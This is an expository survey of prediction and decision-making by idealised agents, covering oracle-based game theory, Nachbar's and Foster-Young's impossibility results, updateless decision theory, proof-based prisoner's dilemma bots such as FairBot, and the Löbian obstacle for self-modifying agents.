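If both players have a halting oracle but B doesn't use it, A can win every time. A writes a test program that runs B's code, stops if the result is heads and loops forever otherwise. A then asks the oracle whether the test program stops, and plays heads if it does and tails if it doesn't. This method fails when B's code consults the oracle, because the test program then has to consult it too, and a halting oracle works only for programs that don't consult an oracle.

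A stronger oracle doesn't help if both players have it. The four-cell argument applies at every level, because a deterministic machine remains deterministic when it consults an oracle that always gives the same answer to the same question.

In 1987 the economist Ken Binmore concluded from this that perfect rationality is, in one sense, an unattainable ideal. In a passage that Fallenstein and colleagues quote, he imagines two machines exchanging numbers that encode their programs before they play. A universal machine can predict the other machine perfectly, he says, but it cannot do so "and simultaneously participate in the action of the game".

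Nachbar (1996), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, describes Binmore's problem as finding a decision procedure that takes a description of any opponent's procedure as input and returns a best reply. No procedure does this for matching pennies, even if players can randomise. Some games in which two deterministic players could settle on mutual best replies also have no such procedure, because there are too many possible opponents. David Canning showed in 1992 that restricting the class of procedures can solve the problem in many of these games, but the restriction must then include a rule for choosing among the possible outcomes.

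### Nash equilibrium and the grain of truth

Binmore's argument concerns players who must predict each other's actual choices. We could instead require each player to predict only the probabilities with which the other chooses. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which every strategy is a best response to the others. If B plays heads with probability q, A expects to gain 2q − 1 from heads and 1 − 2q from tails. These are equal only when q is 1/2, and the same calculation applies to B, so the only equilibrium of matching pennies is for both players to randomise evenly. Each can then predict the other's probabilities correctly without contradiction.

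But this doesn't explain why they would randomise evenly. If B does, A expects to gain 0 from heads, tails or any mixture of the two, so A has no reason to prefer the equilibrium strategy. A common answer is that players learn to play an equilibrium by playing the same game many times.

Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer made this answer precise in 1993. In a repeated game, a strategy is a rule that gives probabilities for the player's next action after every possible history. Each player starts with a prior over the opponent's strategies, updates it by Bayes' rule and plays a best response, discounting later rewards. A prior contains a *grain of truth* if it gives positive probability, however small, to the strategy the opponent actually uses. Kalai and Lehrer proved that if both priors contain a grain of truth, the players learn to predict each other and their play comes to resemble a Nash equilibrium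 of the repeated game.

The learning half of this theorem resembles the dominance argument for Solomonoff's mixture. If A's prior gives B's strategy a weight of 1/1,000, A loses at most about 10 bits more in total than someone who knew B's strategy from the start. Kalai and Lehrer put no limit on the players' computing power, so each can find a best response however hard it is to compute.

The survey article *Belief Learning* points out that the players learn to predict only what actually happens, so A may be wrong forever about how B would respond to a move A never makes. Patient players may also have very many equilibria to settle on.

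A larger difficulty is ensuring that the priors contain a grain of truth. Each player's strategy is a best response to a prior, so the priors have to include strategies that are best responses to priors. Wyeth and colleagues define the *grain of truth problem* as finding a reasonably large class of strategies that contains the best responses to beliefs about that class.

### Grim triggers in the prisoner's dilemma

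Kalai and Lehrer gave a small class of strategies that works. In each round of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player cooperates or defects. Suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. A *grim trigger* strategy cooperates until either player defects and then defects forever. Let g(t) be the grim trigger strategy that defects on round t if nobody has defected earlier, and let g(∞) be the one that never defects first.

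For example, suppose A thinks B is playing either g(10), with probability q, or g(∞). Each round of delay reduces the value of a reward by 10%, and all totals here are valued as of round 9. If A defects first on round 9, A gets 5 that round and 1 in each later round, for a total of 14. If A never defects first, A gets a total of 30 against g(∞) and 11.1 against g(10), for an average of 30 − 18.9q. Waiting until round 10 to defect is always worse than one of these two plans. So A should defect on round 9 if q is above about 0.85, and otherwise never defect first. The best response is therefore g(9) or g(∞), and both belong to the class.

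The same holds for any prior over the class. Once either player defects, every strategy in the class defects forever, so the best reply is to defect. Until then both players cooperate, so A only has to choose when to defect first, and each choice corresponds to a grim trigger strategy.

This class is too small to settle the question, because it depends on the payoffs of one known game and leaves out most ways of playing that game. If B defects once and then cooperates again, every strategy in the class gives that behavior probability zero, and A can no longer use Bayes' rule to predict what B will do. But the class of all strategies is too large, because it is uncountable and no prior can give every strategy in it a positive weight.

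### Nachbar's theorem

Nachbar showed that many natural classes between these extremes fail too. His 1996 paper, which appeared in print in 1997, proved this for players who optimise exactly. Nachbar (2003), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, published in its final form in 2005, extended the proof to players who may randomise and only nearly optimise. The theorem concerns the sets of strategies that the players consider possible for each other, and it uses these conditions:

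- **Learnability.** If both players use strategies from these sets, their forecasts become accurate, except perhaps on a vanishing share of rounds.
- **Caution and symmetry.** A player who considers a strategy possible also considers its trivial variants possible, such as the same strategy with heads and tails swapped. Each player's set also contains counterparts of the strategies in the other's set.
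- **Purity.** For every strategy that randomises, the set contains a deterministic one that only takes actions to which the randomising strategy gives more than some fixed minimum probability.
- **Consistency.** Each player has a strategy that is a best response to their own beliefs, or as close to one as we like, and that the opponent considers possible.

In matching pennies and many other repeated games, no beliefs satisfy all of these conditions. The table shows how different sets fail in matching pennies. The middle column, labelled CSP, combines caution, symmetry and purity.

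| Strategies each player considers possible | Learnable | CSP | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomise evenly on every round | yes | no | yes |
| Randomise evenly, always heads, always tails | yes | yes | no |
| Every strategy that a program can compute | yes | yes | no |
| Every strategy | no | yes | yes |

The second row is Nachbar's own example. If B always plays heads, A will notice and should then play heads every time, but none of the three strategies adapts to the opponent. One best response for A is to play either side on the first round and then copy B's first choice forever. Similarly, one for B is to play either side on the first round and then the opposite of A's first choice forever.

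Suppose both players start with heads. From the second round on, A plays heads and B plays tails, so A loses every time. Once A has seen B play both heads and tails, A can rule out "always heads" and "always tails", which leaves only the hypothesis that B randomises evenly. A therefore keeps forecasting a 1/2 chance of heads and sees no reason to change, even though B is certain to play tails.

The proof of the theorem relies on what Nachbar calls an *evil twin*. In matching pennies, the evil twin of any deterministic strategy s that B considers possible for A is a strategy for B that always plays the opposite of what s plays. Caution and symmetry imply that A considers this twin possible. Learnability implies that if A used s against the twin, A would eventually predict a loss on nearly every round. Randomising evenly would give an average payoff of 0, so A would want to abandon s. A best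 response has to remain best after every history that the player considers possible, so s is not a best response to A's beliefs.

This leaves strategies that randomise. If one of them is a best response, so is any deterministic strategy that only takes actions the randomising strategy might take. Under the purity condition, the set contains such a deterministic strategy, and the evil twin rules it out. For players who only nearly optimise, the minimum probability in the purity condition limits how much worse the deterministic strategy can be. If that minimum is 1/4 and each round of delay reduces rewards by 10%, the deterministic strategy falls short of the best response by at most 40 times as much as the randomising strategy does.

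The proof therefore depends on caution and symmetry, and purity extends it to players who randomise. The theorem holds even though the players have unlimited power to optimise. It rules out the class of all computable strategies, because if a player's beliefs make this class learnable, the best responses to those beliefs are not computable. A halting oracle doesn't help, because the strategies computable with it satisfy the same conditions. A best response to beliefs that make this larger class learnable therefore needs something stronger than the oracle, much as the best predictor for sources with an oracle needs a stronger oracle.

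The theorem doesn't cover the prisoner's dilemma, where defecting is better in any single round whatever the other player does. It also doesn't show that learning must fail. *Belief Learning* notes that some models converge to equilibrium despite violating consistency. Norman (2022) argues that convergence requires players to learn only optimal play, not every strategy in the set. He shows that this weaker condition is compatible with consistency in many of the games Nachbar's theorem covers, including coordination games, where players gain by making matching choices. Caution and symmetry are also open to dispute, since a player who knows the opponent's payoffs might reasonably rule out some strategies. Wyeth and colleagues keep a very large class of strategies and solve the grain of truth problem with reflective oracles, as a later section explains.

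### Players with slightly random payoffs

Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, proved an impossibility theorem that places no restrictions on the players' beliefs. They add a random amount to every payoff, drawn once from a continuous range before the first round. Each player knows the range but sees only their own payoffs. In some games, at least one player then never learns to predict the other, and that player's forecasts differ substantially from the true probabilities a positive fraction of the time.

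The argument is simplest for players who care only about the current round. Suppose A's payoffs in matching pennies are 1.02 for matching on heads, 0.97 for matching on tails, −1.01 for playing heads against tails and −0.99 for playing tails against heads. A is willing to randomise only if heads and tails have the same expected payoff, which requires A to assign a probability of exactly 66/133, or about 0.496, to the opponent playing heads. If A assigns a probability of 0.5 instead, A plays heads for certain.

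A's forecast depends on A's initial beliefs about B and on the moves so far. There are countably many finite histories, so A can make only countably many different forecasts. The probability that A's random payoffs make A exactly indifferent between heads and tails under any of them is zero. The same is true of B, so both players choose heads or tails with certainty on every round. If both forecasts were close to the truth, each player would be nearly certain of the other's choice and would play the winning reply, but the four-cell argument shows that they cannot both do so.

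James Jordan used this kind of argument in 1993 to show that short-sighted players cannot learn an equilibrium that requires randomising. Foster and Young show that prediction is also impossible for players who plan ahead, no matter how far.

Their theorem is also more general in the computing power it allows. A forecasting rule can be any function of the history, whether or not a program can compute it, so the theorem covers players with a halting oracle or anything stronger. The obstacle is that each player lacks information about the other's payoffs. Players learn more about these payoffs as they play, but never enough to predict the next move reliably.

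The proof depends on exact optimisation and a continuous range of payoffs. A player who accepts a choice slightly worse than the best can still randomise when heads and tails are nearly equal in value. Kalai and Lehrer found that if only finitely many payoffs are possible, a positive prior probability on the true ones can be enough for learning. Foster and Young add that an outside observer may still see regular averages. In *fictitious play*, for example, each player forecasts the other's next move from the frequencies of past moves and plays the best reply. In matching pennies, both players' frequencies of heads then approach 1/2, the Nash equilibrium probability, though neither player randomises.

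## Choosing actions with a halting oracle or unlimited proof search

Nachbar's players forecast each other from past moves. An agent that has the source code of its opponent, or of the whole world it acts in, could instead try to prove what will happen, using a provability oracle to check which statements have proofs. In the 2010s, researchers at MIRI and on the forum LessWrong defined such agents exactly. They found that being able to prove facts about its own choice can lead an agent to choose badly.

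### A world program that contains the agent

The standard test case is *Newcomb's problem*. An agent faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box, and can take only the opaque box ("one-box") or both ("two-box"). A reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted one-boxing, and left it empty otherwise. An agent who reasons that the contents are already fixed takes both boxes and gets $1,000, while an agent who one-boxes gets $1,000,000.

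Wei Dai proposed *updateless decision theory* (UDT) in 2009 to deal with such cases. *UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) describes an agent that considers policies, which are rules that assign an action to every observation. For each policy, the agent calculates the expected utility of the world assuming that its own algorithm follows that policy. It then chooses the policy with the highest expected utility. The predictor's forecast depends on the same algorithm, so the box is full if the agent one-boxes.

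Vladimir Slepnev made this precise for a world without randomness. The world is a program U that returns the agent's utility as a number. U contains the agent's program A, which has the source code of both. If A ran U, U would run A again, and so on forever. A instead searches for proofs in PA of statements of the form "if A takes action a, then U returns u", and takes the action for which it has proved the highest u.

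### How an agent can talk itself out of 10 dollars

Suppose A can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and U returns the value of the bill A takes. PA proves "if A takes the 5, U returns 5" and "if A takes the 10, U returns 10" directly from U's code. In logic, "if P, then Q" is also true whenever P is false. So if PA proves that A doesn't take the 10, it also proves "if A takes the 10, U returns 0". Theorists call this a *spurious counterfactual*, because it follows only from the fact that A doesn't take the 10.

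An agent that looks for a 0 first when it evaluates the $10 bill, and for a 5 first when it evaluates the $5 bill, falls into this trap. We can reason inside PA as follows:

1. Suppose PA proves that A takes the 5.
2. Then PA also proves that A doesn't take the 10, and so proves "if A takes the 10, U returns 0".
3. A looks for this statement first, so it values the $10 bill at 0.
4. A values the $5 bill at 5, so it takes the 5.

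PA has now proved "if PA proves that A takes the $5, then A takes the $5". By Löb's theorem, PA proves that A takes the $5. If PA is sound, meaning it proves only true statements, A does take the $5. A's belief that taking the $10 would bring nothing is true as a statement of logic, but wrong about what would happen if A took the $10.

Step 3 needs a known search order. Otherwise A might first find a proof of the $10 bill's true value, and PA could not prove that A values the bill at 0. Benson-Tilsen gives A a provability oracle for PA. A then finds any proof that exists, so only the order in which it tries the possible utilities matters. His theorem gives A's choice in terms of the true payoffs and the first utility A tries for each action.

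| First utility tried for the 5 | First utility tried for the 10 | Bill the agent takes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0 | 0 | whichever the tie-break rule favours |

In the last row, a tie-break in favour of the 5 is enough to make the Löb argument work again. The third row uses the only order that is safe in general. Benson-Tilsen proves that if we know only the actions and the possible utilities, we can guarantee the agent the best attainable utility only if it tries the highest possible utility first for every action. If it first tries a lower value for some action A, there is a world in which another action beats that value, so the agent never takes A, however high A's actual utility would be.

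### Slepnev's agent and the chicken rule

Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, blocks spurious counterfactuals with a rule that he credits partly to Vladimir Nesov. The agent uses a halting oracle only to learn what PA proves, and it follows three steps:

1. If PA proves that A does not take some action a, take a at once.
2. Otherwise, for each action a, find a utility u such that PA proves "if A takes a, U returns u". If there is no such u for some action, give up.
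3. Take the action with the highest utility found.

The first step is known as "playing chicken with the universe". If PA proved that A doesn't take some action, A would take an action PA had ruled out, and PA would have proved something false. So if PA is sound, it never proves such a statement. The first step then never applies, but it still protects A, because a spurious counterfactual about an action needs a proof that A won't take that action. The Löb argument about the two bills also fails. If PA proved that A takes the 5, it would prove that A doesn't take the 10, and A would respond by taking the 10.

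Slepnev uses the rule to show that the agent one-boxes in Newcomb's problem. His world program U runs A once to fill the boxes and once more to pay out. PA can prove from U's code alone that one-boxing returns 1,000,000 and two-boxing returns 1,000, without analysing how A works. If PA also proved that one-boxing returns 42, the two statements about one-boxing would together imply that A doesn't one-box, which a sound PA never proves. The agent therefore finds only the values 1,000,000 and 1,000, and one-boxes. It cooperates with an exact copy of itself in the prisoner's dilemma for the same reason, since PA proves that the two copies make the same choice.

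The oracle is essential to this proof. An earlier version of the agent searched for proofs up to a fixed length, but the world program didn't determine what that length should be. PA can also prove the output of any ordinary program that halts, whereas an agent with an oracle can make a choice that is fully determined but not provable in PA. We can prove that Slepnev's agent one-boxes, but only by assuming that PA is sound, which PA cannot prove.

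The agent now takes whichever action PA proves to be best, if PA proves a utility for every action. This condition fails in some worlds, such as one where the first action gives a reward only if PA is consistent and the second only if it isn't. There, PA cannot determine either reward, so the agent gives up. The discussion below his post also left games between players with different payoffs unsolved.

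Benson-Tilsen has other doubts about the rule. The agent seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge, and it might delete the rule from its code if it could. The rule is also hard to extend to agents that use probabilities. Such an agent has to work out what would follow from an action it gives probability 0, and the usual formula for conditional probability then divides by 0. If the agent immediately takes any action it gives probability 0, the only result in one framework may be that the action gets an infinitely small probability.

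The rule can even cause a mistake. In a variant of the choice between the bills, taking the $10 bill pays 10 unless PA proves that the agent doesn't take it, in which case taking it pays 0. Slepnev's agent takes the $5 bill, even though any agent that takes the $10 bill gets 10 if PA is sound.

To see why, let C be the statement "if A takes the 10, then PA proves that A doesn't take the 10". Suppose PA proves C. It then also proves that taking the 10 pays 0. If A takes the 10 anyway, either the chicken rule applied, which requires a proof that A doesn't take the 10, or A found a proof that taking the 10 pays more than 5. Combined with the proof that it pays 0, the latter also gives a proof that A doesn't take the 10. So if PA proves C, C is true, and by Löb's theorem PA proves C. The agent therefore values the $10 bill at 0. In effect, it imagines taking the bill only because of the chicken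 rule, and in that case the bill is worthless.

### Cooperation between programs that read each other

In *program equilibrium*, each player submits a program that reads the other player's program and then moves. In the same prisoner's dilemma as before, mutual cooperation gives each player 3, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 5 while the other player gets 0. One program cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. If both players submit it, both get 3. A player who switches to any other program faces a defector and gets at most 1, so neither gains by switching. But *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria of the Prisoner’s Dilemma* (2022) points out that this equilibrium is brittle because it requires both players to submit exactly the same program. A single extra space in one program's code would make both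 defect.

In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Barasz, Christiano and colleagues replaced the comparison of code with a search for proofs. Their *FairBot* cooperates if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects.

Two FairBots cooperate with each other by Löb's theorem, although it would also look consistent for both to defect because neither finds a proof. Let S be the statement that both FairBots cooperate. If PA proves S, then PA proves that each one's opponent cooperates, so both cooperate. This reasoning can be carried out within PA, so PA proves "if PA proves S, then S". By Löb's theorem, PA then proves S, so both FairBots find the proof they need and cooperate. The argument uses only the rule that each program follows, so it also works for two FairBots written by different people in different languages.

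If PA is sound, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. Any program playing against FairBot therefore gets at most 3 if it cooperates and at most 1 if it defects.

Small changes to the rule can reverse the outcome. For example, a program might defect if PA proves that its opponent defects, and cooperate otherwise. Two such programs defect against each other, even though the program sounds more generous than FairBot because it cooperates when it finds no proof. If S is the statement that both programs defect, the same argument shows that PA proves S, so both defect.

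FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although it could defect and get 5. *PrudentBot* takes the 5. It cooperates with an opponent if two conditions hold:

- PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
- PA, with the added axiom that PA is consistent, proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects.

PrudentBot needs the extra axiom to prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot. FairBot defects because PA doesn't prove that DefectBot cooperates. Proving this requires showing that PA doesn't prove a falsehood, which PA cannot show about itself. With the extra axiom, the second condition holds for FairBot and for another PrudentBot, and the Löb argument then gives mutual cooperation as before. The table shows what each program gets.

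| | Against DefectBot | Against CooperateBot | Against FairBot | Against PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| PrudentBot | 1 | 5 | 3 | 3 |

PrudentBot's choice depends partly on what its opponent would do against DefectBot, which isn't in the game. *Yet more modal combat* proposes a program whose choice depends only on the actual game. It defects if a weak theory proves that the opponent cooperates, and otherwise cooperates if a stronger theory proves it. If the weak theory is PA and the stronger one adds the axiom that PA is consistent, this program gets 5 by defecting against CooperateBot, and it cooperates with its own copy. However, it and FairBot defect against each other. FairBot cooperates only if PA proves that the new program cooperates. If PA proved that, it would also prove that FairBot cooperates, and the new program would then defect.

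These programs find a proof in the prisoner's dilemma because both players can do well at once, but in matching pennies one player always loses. Suppose A, who wins if the coins match, plays heads if PA proves that B plays heads, and otherwise plays tails. B, who wins if they differ, plays heads if PA proves that A plays tails, and otherwise plays tails. If PA proved that A plays tails, B would play heads, and PA could prove this by checking B's proof. A would then play heads, contradicting the proof. So PA cannot prove that A plays tails, and B plays tails. A therefore has no proof that B plays heads, so A also plays tails and wins. B loses because "A plays tails" is true but PA cannot prove it.

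### Cooperation with a finite proof search

FairBot as defined above needs a provability oracle, or some shortcut, because a search for a proof that doesn't exist never ends. A practical version would check only proofs of up to k symbols and defect if it found none. But Löb's theorem doesn't limit the length of the proofs it guarantees, so two limited FairBots might both stop searching too early and defect.

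Critch (2016) proved a bounded version of Löb's theorem that solves this problem. Let S(k) be a statement about a number k, and let f(k) be a limit on proof length that grows faster than any multiple of the logarithm of k. Suppose PA proves, for every large enough k, "if S(k) has a proof of at most f(k) symbols, then S(k)". Then PA proves S(k) for every large enough k.

To apply the theorem, let S(k) be the statement that two FairBots with limit k cooperate. If a proof of S(k) fits within the limit, both programs find it and cooperate, so the condition holds. The theorem then implies that they cooperate whenever k is large enough. Critch notes that this cooperation doesn't depend on how the opponent is implemented, unlike the earlier equilibria of Moshe Tennenholtz (2004) and Lance Fortnow (2009), which relied on testing whether the two programs were equal.

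Each program's proof about the other can fit within the same length limit as the other's search, because the Löb argument shows that a proof exists without listing every step of that search. Finding the proof can still be far too slow. With an alphabet of two symbols, there are about 10^301 strings of 1,000 symbols, so a program that tries them all could not finish in our universe. Critch's theorem shows that cooperation doesn't require an oracle, but players who wanted to use the theorem would need a faster way to find the proof.

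### Fair problems that defeat a given agent

MIRI researchers also studied a simpler agent called *modal UDT*, named after the modal logic of provability, which treats "PA proves that ..." as a logical operator. The agent goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome, it checks the actions in order and takes the first one that provably leads to that outcome. If it finds no such action for any outcome, it takes a default action. *From halting oracles to modal logic* explains how to turn such an algorithm into logical formulas, starting with a world that returns 10 for one action and 5 for the other.

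Modal UDT doesn't need a separate chicken rule, because it starts by looking for an action that provably gets the best outcome. With the two bills, it first searches for a PA proof that taking the 5 returns 10. If PA is sound, no such proof exists, because the agent would respond to one by taking the 5 and getting 5, which would make the proved statement false. The agent then finds a proof that taking the 10 returns 10, and takes the 10.

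But for any agent of this type, there is a *fair* problem on which it does worse than a much simpler program. A problem is fair if the payoff depends only on the action and not on how the agent chose it. In the problem for modal UDT, the world program computes what modal UDT does on this same problem, then pays any agent $5 for taking that action and $10 for taking the other one. Such problems are called "evil" in the literature.

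Modal UDT always gets $5 here, because its action always matches modal UDT's action. PA can prove this, so a proof that either action returns $10 would imply that the agent doesn't take that action. But the agent would take the action if it found such a proof, so no such proof exists. The agent then looks for a proof that an action returns $5, finds one for action 1, and takes action 1. A program that always takes action 2 gets $10. For every agent, action 1 pays $5 and action 2 pays $10, just as with the two bills, but modal UDT can't prove this from the world program's code.

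This diagonal argument shows that even with a provability oracle, no single agent of this type gets the best payoff on every fair problem. How much this counts against modal UDT depends on what it is compared with. Another agent in its place could have earned $10, but if modal UDT itself had chosen action 2, the world would have calculated that choice and still paid $5.

A stronger proof system solves any particular evil problem. In the example, adding the axiom "PA does not prove that PA is inconsistent" is enough. With this axiom, the agent can prove that the version using only PA takes action 1. The world still compares the agent's action with that of the old version, so the agent can prove that action 2 pays $10, and it takes action 2. The strengthened agent has its own evil problem, which requires a further axiom.

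A restricted optimality result generalises this example. If PA can prove that a problem is fair, then some finite set of true axioms lets modal UDT get the best payoff that any agent can get. The simplest such set lists the payoff of each action. *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* proves a version that compares modal UDT with any rival of the same general type. Modal UDT does at least as well as the rival if its proof system can prove the rival's action and outcome. Since the problem is fair, modal UDT can then prove that it would get the same outcome by taking the same action. It takes that action unless it has already found one that is at least as good.

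The discussion of that result credits Benja Fallenstein and Marcello Herreshoff with a simplification that replaces the special axioms for each problem with a strong enough consistency statement, like the one in the example. This works because such statements eventually settle every question that the modal logic can express about these agents, though the strength required still depends on the problem.

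The guarantee covers worlds that run the agent to determine its action, but not worlds that predict its action by searching for proofs about it. Suppose one world gives a reward if PA proves that the agent takes action 1, and another gives a reward if PA proves that it takes action 2. A program that always takes action 1 gets the reward in the first world, and one that always takes action 2 gets it in the second, but no modal agent gets it in both.

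The reason is that these agents learn about their world only by asking what PA proves. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove everything, so the agent would get "yes" to every question in both worlds and take the same action in each. PA can prove this. To win in both worlds, the agent would need PA to prove that the agent takes different actions in them. PA would then prove its own consistency, which contradicts Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

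### When the agent can simulate its predictor

Gary Drescher proposed a version of Newcomb's problem, called *agent simulates predictor*, in which extra computing power seems to hurt the agent. The predictor can't run the agent in detail and relies on a general understanding of how the agent decides. The agent can simulate the predictor and learn whether the opaque box contains $1,000,000. Whatever it learns, taking both boxes then pays $1,000 more than taking only the opaque box. The predictor can work out that the agent will reason this way, so it leaves the opaque box empty and the agent gets only $1,000. A simple program that always takes only the opaque box would get $1,000,000 from the same predictor.

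*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* gives two formal models of when this happens. The models use Peano arithmetic (PA) and ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which can prove that PA is sound. The agent looks for a proof that some action pays $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, then $1,000, then $0, and takes the action from the first proof it finds. The predictor fills the opaque box only if it finds a proof that the agent one-boxes.

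| Predictor searches | Agent searches | Agent takes | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| all proofs in PA | ZFC proofs up to length N | one box | $1,000,000 |
| ZFC proofs up to length N | all proofs in PA | both boxes | $1,000 |

In the first model, the agent's search is finite, so PA can prove its result. ZFC has a short proof that the predictor's forecast will therefore be correct. If N is large enough, the agent finds a proof that one-boxing pays $1,000,000. It finds no proof that either action pays $1,001,000, so it one-boxes.

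In the second model, only the predictor's search is finite, and PA can prove whether the opaque box is full. If it is full, PA proves that two-boxing pays $1,001,000, and the agent takes both boxes. If it is empty, PA proves that two-boxing pays $1,000 and doesn't prove that any action pays more, so the agent again takes both. ZFC has a short proof that the agent takes both boxes in either case. The predictor finds this proof and leaves the box empty.

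According to a comment on these models, the agent in the second model may be right to two-box, because PA doesn't prove that ZFC is consistent and so the agent has no proof that the predictor is reliable. The comment still calls it worrying that PA proves that one-boxing pays $0 but doesn't prove that it pays $1,000,000. The $0 statement is in effect another spurious counterfactual, since it treats the empty box as fixed even though the box is empty only because the agent two-boxes.

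Extra power doesn't always hurt the agent. In a related problem, the predictor runs the agent for N steps and assumes it will two-box if it hasn't finished by then. The predictor can also use the oracle whenever the agent's program does. Slepnev's agent one-boxes and gets the million if N is large enough. It finishes quickly because the oracle answers each question in a single step, and PA can prove that the forecast matches the agent's choice because the predictor runs the agent.

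The same disadvantage can arise between two players. *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* discusses Slepnev's 2011 game between a human and a UDT agent that can fully simulate the human. Each writes down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the amount they wrote, and otherwise both get nothing. If the human writes 9, the agent learns this from its simulation, and its best reply is 1. A human who expects this reply can write 9 and get nine times as much as the agent. The agent would do better if it always wrote 5 and the human could foresee this, because the human's best reply would then be 5. But once the agent has proved that the human writes 9, it can't find any action that gets it more than 1.

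## Why an agent cannot prove its own reasoning sound

The agents in the previous section use proofs to choose a single action. An agent that can build another agent or rewrite its own code has to prove something about a reasoner that may use the same proof system. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this case in a 2013 draft, announced in the post *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*. A *tiling agent* approves the construction of agents very similar to itself, with similar goals, so the design repeats across generations like tiles on a floor. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found that Löb's theorem is an obstacle to the most straightforward way of building one.

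### The Löbian obstacle

Suppose agent A controls the valves of a water tank and must never let it overflow. A works in a theory T, which is PA plus a description of the tank. It takes an action only if T proves "if A takes this action, the tank never overflows". A now considers handing control to a faster successor B, which follows the same rule and uses the same theory. To approve B, A would have to reason as follows:

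1. B will take some action b, though A can't tell in advance which one.
2. B acts only on proofs, so T proves "if B takes b, the tank never overflows".
3. Therefore, if B takes b, the tank never overflows.
4. B takes b, so the tank never overflows.

Step 3 moves from "T proves S" to S, where S is the statement in quotation marks in step 2. Since A doesn't know which action B will take, T has to prove "if T proves S, then S" for every action b. By Löb's theorem, T then proves S itself for every b, including opening the inlet valve and leaving it open, and B's rule would no longer exclude any action. If B left the valve open because of that proof, the tank would overflow and T would have proved something false. So if T is sound, A cannot justify step 3 in general and cannot approve B, a problem called the *Löbian obstacle*.

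Löb's theorem allows a theory to prove that a weaker theory is sound. Let PA+1 be PA plus the axiom "if PA proves S, then S" for every sentence S. Let PA+2 add the corresponding axioms about PA+1, and so on. An agent that uses PA+1 can carry out step 3 for a successor that uses PA. The table shows a chain of three successors starting from an agent A₀ that uses PA+3.

| Agent | Theory it uses | Strongest successor it can approve this way |
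|---|---|---|
| A₀ | PA+3 | one that uses PA+2 |
| A₁ | PA+2 | one that uses PA+1 |
| A₂ | PA+1 | one that uses PA |
| A₃ | PA | one that uses something weaker than PA |

A₀ doesn't have to examine A₂ or A₃. It knows that A₁ will build A₂ only if PA+2 proves that doing so is safe, and PA+3 proves that whatever PA+2 proves is true. As a comment on *relating modal polymorphism to pa with soundness* points out, the obstacle doesn't arise when an agent using PA+N+1 builds one using PA+N.

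However, each generation can prove less than the one before. For example, an action might be safe only if PA is consistent. A₂ can prove that it is safe, but A₃ can't, even with much better hardware. Starting from PA+1,000,000 makes the chain longer but still finite. An agent using a theory that includes the axioms of PA+n for every n could approve a successor that uses PA+n for any particular n, but the chain from that successor down is also finite.

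### What an oracle changes

A faster computer doesn't help A with step 3, because the limit is on what T can prove, not on how quickly A can find a proof. A provability oracle for T doesn't help either. To conclude that a provable sentence is true, A still has to assume that T is sound, which is what it was trying to justify.

Unlimited computing does let A approve successors that search less than it does. Suppose B checks only proofs in T of up to N symbols. There are finitely many of these, so T can list them all, prove each conclusion separately, and so prove that everything B can prove is true. This argument may be far too long for anyone to write down, but a provability oracle can confirm in one step that it exists. A can then approve B, but B can't approve a successor with the same limit N in this way, because the list of proofs would not fit within N symbols.

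A could instead have an oracle that decides whether any given sentence of arithmetic is true. If B is an ordinary program that searches for proofs in PA, and the tank's behaviour is computable, then "the tank never overflows under B" can be written as such a sentence, and A can use the oracle to check it. But a successor like A would also have this oracle. By Tarski's theorem, arithmetic cannot define the oracle, so its sentences cannot in general express what such a successor will do.

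The oracle cannot cover all sentences about itself, because one of them would be true exactly when the oracle output "false" for it. A stronger oracle could cover sentences about the original one, but an agent with the stronger oracle still could not verify a successor that has the same one. Halting oracles have the same limit, since each can decide halting for machines that use a weaker oracle in the hierarchy but not for machines that use the oracle itself.

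### Why exact simulation misses the point

A could also run B in advance, check every action and approve B if the tank never overflows, but only if A has more computing power than B. It needs the extra power for the same reason that two equal players can't predict each other by simulation. An agent usually builds a successor to be more capable than itself, so this method doesn't cover the main case of interest.

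*Vinge's principle* is that an agent building a more capable agent will usually have to approve its design without knowing exactly what it will do. The engineers of the chess computer Deep Blue could not predict its moves. But as the wiki entry *Vingean reflection* explains, they knew how it searched the game tree, which gave them good reason to believe that it would try to win and do so effectively.

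*Vingean reflection* is reasoning about another agent, or about one's own future self, without predicting its exact outputs. In the formal work, agent A may refer to agent B's actions only in general statements such as "for every action b that B takes, ...". In their 2015 MIRI technical report *Vingean Reflection*, Fallenstein and Soares ask how an agent can reason reliably about its future versions even when they are far more intelligent than it is.

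### The procrastination paradox

An obvious response to the Löbian obstacle is to find some way for every agent to trust the next one fully. Yudkowsky described what can go wrong in 2013. Suppose an endless line of agents A₀, A₁, A₂ and so on has the goal that one of them presses a button, and it doesn't matter which. On each turn, the current agent either presses the button or leaves it to the next agent. It may do either only if its theory proves that someone will then press the button. Assume also that each agent's theory proves that whatever the next agent's theory proves is true. A₀ can then reason as follows:

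1. If A₀ waits, A₁ will take some action, since pressing the button is always provably good enough.
2. A₁'s theory will prove that this action leads to someone pressing the button.
3. Whatever A₁'s theory proves is true.
4. So if A₀ waits, someone will press the button.

A₀ may therefore wait. The same reasoning allows every later agent to wait, and if they all do, no agent ever presses the button.

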